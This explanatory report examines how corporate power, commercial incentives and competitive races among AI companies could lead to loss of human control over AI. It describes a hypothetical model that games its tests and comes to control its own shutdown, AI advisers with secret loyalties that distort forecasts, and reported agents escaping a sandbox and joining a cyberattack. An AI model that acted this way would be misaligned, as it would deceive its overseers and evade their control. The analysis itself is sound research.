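# Corporate power and the loss of human control over advanced AI

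## What corporate power and loss of control mean here

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The people who run these companies decide what the systems learn to do, who may use them and how much to test them before release. Some researchers fear that this arrangement could lead to people losing control of AI, and that ordinary commercial pressure could cause this without anyone intending it.

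A company's power could lead to people losing control of AI in three different senses, even though more power for the company would seem to give at least some of its people more control. The company's own staff may be unable to control what they have built. They may instead control it so well that everybody else loses their say. Or AI may take over so much of the work in offices and ministries that human decisions stop mattering much, with no one directing the result.

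### Three forms of loss of control

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems pursue goals of their own and people cannot stop them. The trouble starts at the company that builds them. Suppose a firm trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and the model learns to pass them by whatever means work. The engineers are in a hurry and let it write most of the code for its successor. By the time they find out what the first model learned, the successor already runs the computers they would need to shut it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such cases as misalignment, in which the AI system generates the harm even though its makers meant well.

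In a *power grab*, a few people use AI to take power from everyone else. The danger is that the AI obeys them. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. Apex builds AI that does research as well as human scientists, and the US government merges the country's AI projects under a single council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal is dropped. The AI advisers have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve a person or group other than their stated principals, and less advanced models cannot detect it.

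*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. It can happen without anyone acting maliciously and without an AI going rogue. For example, an AI company might sell an insurer software that does the work of half its clerks, and other insurers might buy it too so they don't lose business. The company has made only ordinary sales, but the clerks can no longer strike effectively, and the treasury comes to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, since such citizens work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. Automation could remove that reason.

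Real events might cross these boundaries. 80,000 Hours sees no clear line between humans concentrating power and AI systems doing so, and expects many scenarios to involve some of both. Gradual disempowerment can end with either a small group or no human in control. Grey and Segerie instead divide the risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and class power concentration as systemic. But an executive deliberately using AI against the public would also fit their definition of misuse.

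### Strong over society, weak over its own AI

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in describing power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power in this sense is always over someone or something, so a company can have a great deal of power over customers and legislators but rather little over the model in its own data centre. It can hire lobbyists to influence legislators, but it cannot simply pay to find out what a neural network has learned.

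Some evidence suggests that AI companies are in this position. In a summer 2025 scorecard reproduced by Grey and Segerie, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on their preparedness for extreme risks from AI at or above human level. None scored above a D. The grades come from a single group and are more than a year old, but several of the same companies were forecasting human-level AI within the decade.

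A firm's power over society can make its lack of control over its AI more dangerous, because a firm that can ignore outside inspectors loses the people most likely to catch its mistakes. However, 80,000 Hours notes that a lack of control can also deter people from using AI to seize power, since an AI they distrust might turn on them.

A remedy for one risk can worsen the other. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety, which lowers the odds of an AI takeover, but whoever runs it would hold enormous power. Some measures help with both risks, such as auditing models for hidden objectives, which makes tampering harder for humans and AI systems alike.

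### How extreme power concentration differs from market dominance

*Power concentration* means that a few people or organizations hold much of the economic, political or military power, and it is already common. A company that dominates its market can overcharge customers, weaken rivals and buy influence, but it still answers to courts and tax authorities and needs employees who can quit.

80,000 Hours uses the word "extreme" only for a world in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. In *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post announcing the guide, Hadshar describes a small group with "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". This standard is so high that seizing the government of one large country would not necessarily meet it, because no single institution today makes all of those decisions.

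Stead and Hobbs set a somewhat different threshold. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment is the main difference between this and a monopoly. Company leaders have always needed the support of a board and senior executives, workers could withhold their labour, and rivals could catch up. Loyal AI systems might replace the executives and the workers, and a self-reinforcing lead in AI might keep rivals from catching up. Even a leader's death might not end the entrenchment, because values built into AI systems could outlast the people who chose them.

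As a baseline for how far away this is, 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the $110 trillion world GDP. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds.

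Revenue is an imperfect measure of power. A company whose software ran an army's logistics would have leverage that did not appear in its accounts.

The argument that AI could break the pattern rests largely on wages. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world GDP, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, a similar share might go to AI labour instead, and a company with a temporary monopoly could collect trillions. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI may never become that capable, that competition may keep strong models in many hands, and that voters and existing institutions may defend themselves. It calls extreme concentration "far from guaranteed" but still ranks it among the world's most pressing problems, mainly because the harm would be so large and hard to undo.

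### The companies in December 2026

A *frontier AI company* is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in December 2026. SpaceX and Meta also train large models, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers of those shares got almost no say. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven co-founders jointly own an entity that holds one special share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders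 decide. It lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the entity for 90 days. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats, elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But when the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the equity, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those percentages have probably shifted since. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment and built a stake of about 5%, according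 to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI filed for a public offering in June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla*, expects the listing in 2027.

Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and went public in June. According to Parekh, Musk holds 84% of SpaceX's votes and would hold about 74% of the combined company's votes if SpaceX merged with Tesla on the terms under discussion. Founders have long held most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, through special classes of stock.

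The large technology companies also own stakes in their competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports a projection, made just before Anthropic's listing, that Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without votes. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as hedges on the investors' own AI work and suspects that they stop short of control only because control would raise concerns. That motive is conjecture, but investors can clearly have influence without votes. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once.

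A few founders, or the board of one nonprofit, formally control the leading AI companies, while most of the money comes from investors who cannot outvote them. Investors must therefore rely mainly on the companies' huge need for capital to influence decisions.

*Training* a model means adjusting its billions of numerical parameters until it predicts text well and then, by trial and error, performs tasks well. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Running* the finished model also takes chips, every time somebody uses it. An 80,000 Hours guide cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok 4, the most expensive model when the guide was published. Staying in business can cost far more than one training run. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cites $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure from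 Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

A trained model is easy to copy, so a company with enough chips can run a great many copies at once. Some developers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while others sell access and keep the parameters secret. Rivals can still recover part of a secret model's ability by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can also use its models for its own work before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Outsiders can see little of this *internal deployment*.

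These businesses are still small by the 1% standard. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a figure published alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That revenue would have to grow about 22-fold to reach 1% of world output.

### From commercial pressure to loss of control

Two leaders of AI companies have objected to the way power is concentrating around them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Such statements are easy to make, but even if both men mean them,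 it would not follow that either could change course alone. The reasons form a causal chain.

Investors and customers pay for AI that does valuable work with little supervision, so companies are competing to build it. Their goal is *transformative AI*, which would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A still more capable form, *superintelligence*, would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Competition discourages caution, because a firm that spends three extra months on testing may lose its customers. Inertia in established businesses and institutions can delay the adoption of AI, but it can also keep legislatures from regulating AI quickly.

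If development continues anyway, profits, chips and talent may accumulate at the leading company. That company can then use its models to do its own research. Such *AI R&D automation*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could set off an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI. On Mowshowitz's reading, this is already Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. People inside the leading company would have less and less involvement in important decisions. The company might also gain power over its government by force, through the state's dependence on its systems, or by *regulatory capture*, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry.

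The three forms of loss of control depend on different parts of this chain. An AI takeover could begin inside a company with no political influence if its models were capable enough and its staff had stopped checking them. A corporate power grab requires both a lead over everyone else and models that reliably obey, so poor control over AI would make one harder. Gradual disempowerment could happen with a dozen evenly matched companies and no intelligence explosion. Evidence that one link is weak therefore lowers some of the risks but may leave the others unchanged.

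Customers could interrupt the process by leaving, investors by withholding money, legislators by imposing rules, and boards or employees by refusing to go along. Anthropic has also accepted *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Slowing its development would cost Anthropic more, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling that out unless the rest of the industry slows down too.

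## How commercial incentives shape what AI companies build

Slowing down would be expensive for Anthropic partly because it has promised to spend money it has not yet earned. OpenAI is in a similar position. Both companies raised capital based on expected sales and then planned years of spending on chips and data centres. Only some kinds of AI product could earn enough to cover that spending.

### From investment to product

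The recent valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend mostly on sales that neither company has made yet. Anthropic's offering price in November valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That was about 22 times its annual sales at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or about 25 times its annualised revenue.

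Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate. The total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

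Anthropic has a sensible reason to sign long contracts. It blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year deals. But a company can stop renting short-term capacity in a bad year, whereas it must keep paying for a long contract even if customers leave. Anthropic's suppliers also gain from large commitments. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists agreements worth about $115 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft. All three are also investors in Anthropic, so they gain if its shares rise.

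OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In its latest quarterly results, revenue reached $10 billion and adjusted losses widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

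| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Future spending | $895 billion in commitments | $856 billion planned for computing |
| Sources | Nolan | Dina; Stan |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The company's net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but AP attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment on its financing.

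Neither company has to find all this money soon. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its public offering then raised another $81.3 billion. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments three times over. OpenAI has less money to spare. BriefTea's *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030*, a short news summary, reports that OpenAI expects to use up a $122 billion funding round by 2028 and to have $350 billion in revenue in 2030, seven times its current annualised revenue.

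Wages are a far larger potential source of revenue for AI companies than advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August they were on course to earn about $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), or about 2% of the company's revenue. Wages make up roughly half of world output. Anthropic has described a $30 trillion market to investors (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). That is more than a quarter of world GDP, and the figure makes sense only if customers pay for AI to do work they now pay people to do.

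Anthropic's pricing also favours autonomy. About 83% of its 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage, according to Huxiu. An AI agent that works on a program all night uses far more computing than an employee who asks a chatbot ten questions a day. If a person has to approve each step, the agent spends much of its time waiting and the customer buys less. Falling prices add to the pressure, because a company that charges less per unit must sell more. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively too, and its recent growth came partly from selling agents that automate customers' work.

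AI that speeds up AI research brings in money less directly. It can help a company produce a better model sooner and get more done with researchers whom rivals try to hire away with pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic already tells investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

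Commercial incentives only partly explain what AI companies build. The founders of these companies wanted to build very general AI before they had much revenue, and some would presumably still want to without investors. Commercial pressure probably affects the order and speed of the work more than that goal. It also gives companies a reason to develop some kinds of control, since a customer whose agent deletes a database will switch to a competitor.

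### Why a firm underinvests in preventing catastrophe

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is developing a system that could cause $10 trillion of harm. A $2 billion precaution would cut the probability of that harm by one percentage point. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $100 billion, fifty times what the precaution costs. But the firm cannot lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $1 billion. The firm therefore declines to spend the $2 billion.

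The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986. A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. If a precaution lowers the probability of a harm *H* by Δ*p*, it is worth Δ*p* × *H* to society, but a firm with assets *A* saves only Δ*p* × *A* whenever *A* is smaller than *H*. For the same reason, the firm has too much incentive to release risky products. Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets could earn $3 billion by releasing a model a few months early, but doing so would add one percentage point to the risk of a $10 trillion harm. The firm would come out $2 billion ahead on average, while everybody else's expected loss would be close to $100 billion.

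The more a firm is worth, the more it could lose in a catastrophe. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would save an expected $15 billion by cutting the risk of a catastrophe that wiped out that value by one percentage point, so it would be willing to pay $2 billion to do so. It would still reject a precaution that achieved the same reduction for $20 billion, even though society would gain five times as much. Most of the company's value is also expected future profit, which a catastrophe would wipe out. Shareholders' fear of losing that value could make the company more careful, but the value would no longer exist to compensate victims.

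The example assumes that a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required precautions owes nothing. If the initial probability of catastrophe were 3%, the $2 billion precaution would spare the firm an expected $3 billion in damages, so the firm would save money by taking it. But to apply this rule, a court would have to decide what care a company should have taken against a kind of accident that has never happened.

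Insurance often gives firms a reason to be careful, because an insurer can charge a careless firm more. But Anthropic warns in its filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After an AI takeover, there might be no court in which to sue. Gradual disempowerment can come about through lawful sales for which nobody owes damages, so liability would give even a company with unlimited assets no reason to hold back. In a power grab, the people deciding whether to pay for precautions might expect to benefit from the harm.

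A precaution can also lose a company business, on top of what the company spends on it. Anthropic tells investors that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If a test cost a firm $2 billion and also lost it $5 billion of business to a rival, the firm would weigh $7 billion against the harm it might have to pay for.

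### Are corporations already misaligned superhuman agents?

In 2017, the science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang both argued that we already live with something like misaligned AI. Stross described corporations as very slow AIs. A large corporation can draw on more knowledge and do more than any one person. It may pursue profit in ways that few of its employees would choose, and it is hard to stop.

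Comparing companies to AI models helps explain *proxy goals*, which are measurable stand-ins for what people actually want. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Investors reward a company for revenue, which tracks how useful its products are to customers but leaves out most of the harm to anyone else. A company that charges by usage also earns money when an AI agent spends hours on a useless task, at least until the customer notices.

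Commercial incentives also explain why good intentions at the top may change little. Sam Altman had called advertising in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort", but OpenAI introduced it anyway. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and observes that it did not stop him from taking Anthropic public. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He may be right, but a successor who disagreed would still inherit Anthropic's data-centre contracts.

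The analogy between corporations and advanced AI is much weaker as a description of how dangerous a corporation is. A corporation takes weeks to agree on a plan and months to hire people to carry it out, while an AI system can start thousands of copies of itself as fast as it can get the chips to run them. Adding employees also gives a company more labour but not necessarily better ideas. A thousand ordinary chess players voting on each move, for example, would still lose to a good chess program.

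The people in a corporation can also refuse an order, tell a journalist about it or resign. Courts can fine a company, seize its property or dissolve it, and it cannot escape by copying itself onto somebody else's computers. Its goals are also less rigid than the analogy implies. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though a company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would probably have agreed. In February, President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

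These differences could shrink. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. Rapid sales growth explains much of the increase, and revenue per employee does not measure how much work the models do. But if AI systems took over most of a company's work, the company could act much faster and would have fewer employees who might object, so the analogy would fit better.

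### When safety is good business

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that commercial incentives can promote AI safety. He writes that the company's strategy is to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", an idea he calls a race to the top. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit. Amodei's position gives him an interest in the argument, but parts of it are plausible.

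Large customers have reason to want dependable AI. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers who spend over $100,000, and a bank or hospital among them could lose far more than it pays for its subscription if a model leaked its records. Anthropic also markets itself as trustworthy, and it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

Employees also have influence. An engineer who could easily join a competitor can insist on more testing, and a company that depends on such engineers may agree. This helps only if enough of them care more about safety than about a better offer, since less scrupulous rivals can also afford large salaries.

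Concern for reputation pushes AI companies most strongly to prevent failures that customers can see. A bank will notice if an AI agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong. It has no way to tell whether the next model has a one in a thousand or a one in a hundred chance of escaping its developer's control, so it cannot reward a developer for lowering that chance. Some work that customers will pay for also reduces the risk, since a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful to the bank and less likely to take over.

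A company that shows restraint may also lose customers. Anthropic warns investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or stop buying. Some buyers may admire the company for refusing, but others will prefer a supplier on good terms with the government.

### What the largest companies disclose about AI risks

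If companies attend mainly to harms they expect to pay for, they should write more about those harms than about catastrophes in their public documents. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including the top 100 by market value. They used a language model to find statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks, and people then checked every classification.

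Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none. Discrimination came up most often, at 41 of the top 100, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 35. Only four companies acknowledged that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities, and two mentioned misalignment. None acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety.

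In an earlier survey, 272 experts rated power concentration, competitive racing and dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks for 2025 to 2030. Across all 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe the experts rated a risk and how often companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

Many of these omissions are innocent, since a food manufacturer, for example, has little reason to discuss a race to build superintelligence in its annual report. Developers of general-purpose AI are a better test. The top 100 included 13 of them, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. This is consistent with companies concentrating on harms that already lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, although 13 companies are too few to show that they do.

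There is less evidence on what companies do about the risks. Seventy-one of the top 100 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to match a measure to a risk. Since only 68 had acknowledged any of the 24 risks, at least three companies reported measures without acknowledging a risk. Disclosures also might not reflect what a company does, since it could manage a risk well without reporting it or describe one at length without acting on it.

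The study covers only companies that had listed their shares by December 2025, so it leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since been much more forthcoming than the companies in the sample. It warns in its filing that its models might operate outside its control and that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". It had a legal reason to be frank, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger the company described before they bought shares.

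Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and on the measures that address each one. They point to a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Companies can measure emissions in tonnes, but nobody yet has a comparable way to measure the probability that a model will escape its developer's control.

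## How competition between companies lowers safety margins

A company with rivals can lose customers as well as time by doing extra testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

### The race to the precipice

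*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of competitive pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

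Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can still win if it picks a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which makes its score slightly higher than the leader's. It would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking therefore pays only if

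*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, before its rival has a reason to cut corners and overtake it. Taking fewer precautions would only increase its own risk of disaster, so it sets its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1, as Armstrong and colleagues report.

For example, if the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader would take every precaution.

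With more teams, the leader is usually less far ahead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the best team leads the second by 1/(*n* + 1) on average. At maximal enmity, the expected level of safety equals this average lead, so the chance of disaster is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, or not even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

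| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions sharply, while a team without that information takes moderate ones. Risk also falls when skill matters more than skipping precautions. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 while safety still ran from 0 to 1, two fully informed teams at maximal enmity would have a 42% chance of disaster instead of 67%.

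These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model leaves out safety work that makes a product better, such as training an AI to follow instructions reliably. It has no regulator who could punish a careless winner. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival doing the same. Adding any of these features would probably lower the risk. But the model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, while in practice a company in third place might also lose control of its AI.

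### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause in response at any moment. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's AI is ahead of that research. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

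If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. So competing firms do not always race, even without a government. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies can already hide capabilities this way by using their best models internally before releasing them.

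An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival notices only after a delay. If the delay is long, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop. Noticing a stop sooner usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

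Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it usually makes restraint easier. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the effect depends on what a team learns. A team has a reason to hurry when it learns how close a rival is, but learning that the rival has slowed down gives it a reason to slow down too, though only if it still has a chance to respond.

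People may also respond to a race differently from the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human players choose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. If executives behave the same way, a severe danger may do little to slow a company that is behind. However, the players had far less to lose than a company would.

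### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models a race among three companies. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and moving more slowly gives safety research time to reduce the danger.

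Let *V* be the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint profits would accept the delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A company deciding for itself requires

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies. The first term is *Nr* rather than *r* because each company counts only its own share of the hazard its speed creates. In the second term, κ measures how much finishing early improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which makes the first term 0.75% and the second 7.5%. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

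In this scenario, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If all the companies follow a common rule, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk falls to 57%. Slowing down alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring.

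Forcing the companies to devote more computing to safety research helps less than one might expect. When Gan raised the share from 5% to 25% at every company, they responded by racing faster, and the risk fell only to 54%. The risk rose when he added competitors, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four.

The 75% risk is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chose κ to make racing companies spend half their computing on research, so his results cannot prove that real companies race for the prize. If the risk starts at 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%. But the model leaves out sales to customers along the way and any public benefit from faster progress, so a government cannot conclude from it that 69 months is the right length.

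### What the companies have done under pressure

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their safety policies to take account of less careful rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace.

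OpenAI has nevertheless paused twice. In July 2026 hundreds of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then halted training for two weeks, the first time it had paused development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

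These measures soon failed. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. The company said it would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. OpenAI later said that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

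The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept such a loss. But both followed incidents, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since agents that attack other companies expose it to lawsuits. OpenAI may have restarted too soon after the first pause because rivals were catching up, or its engineers may have missed a flaw.

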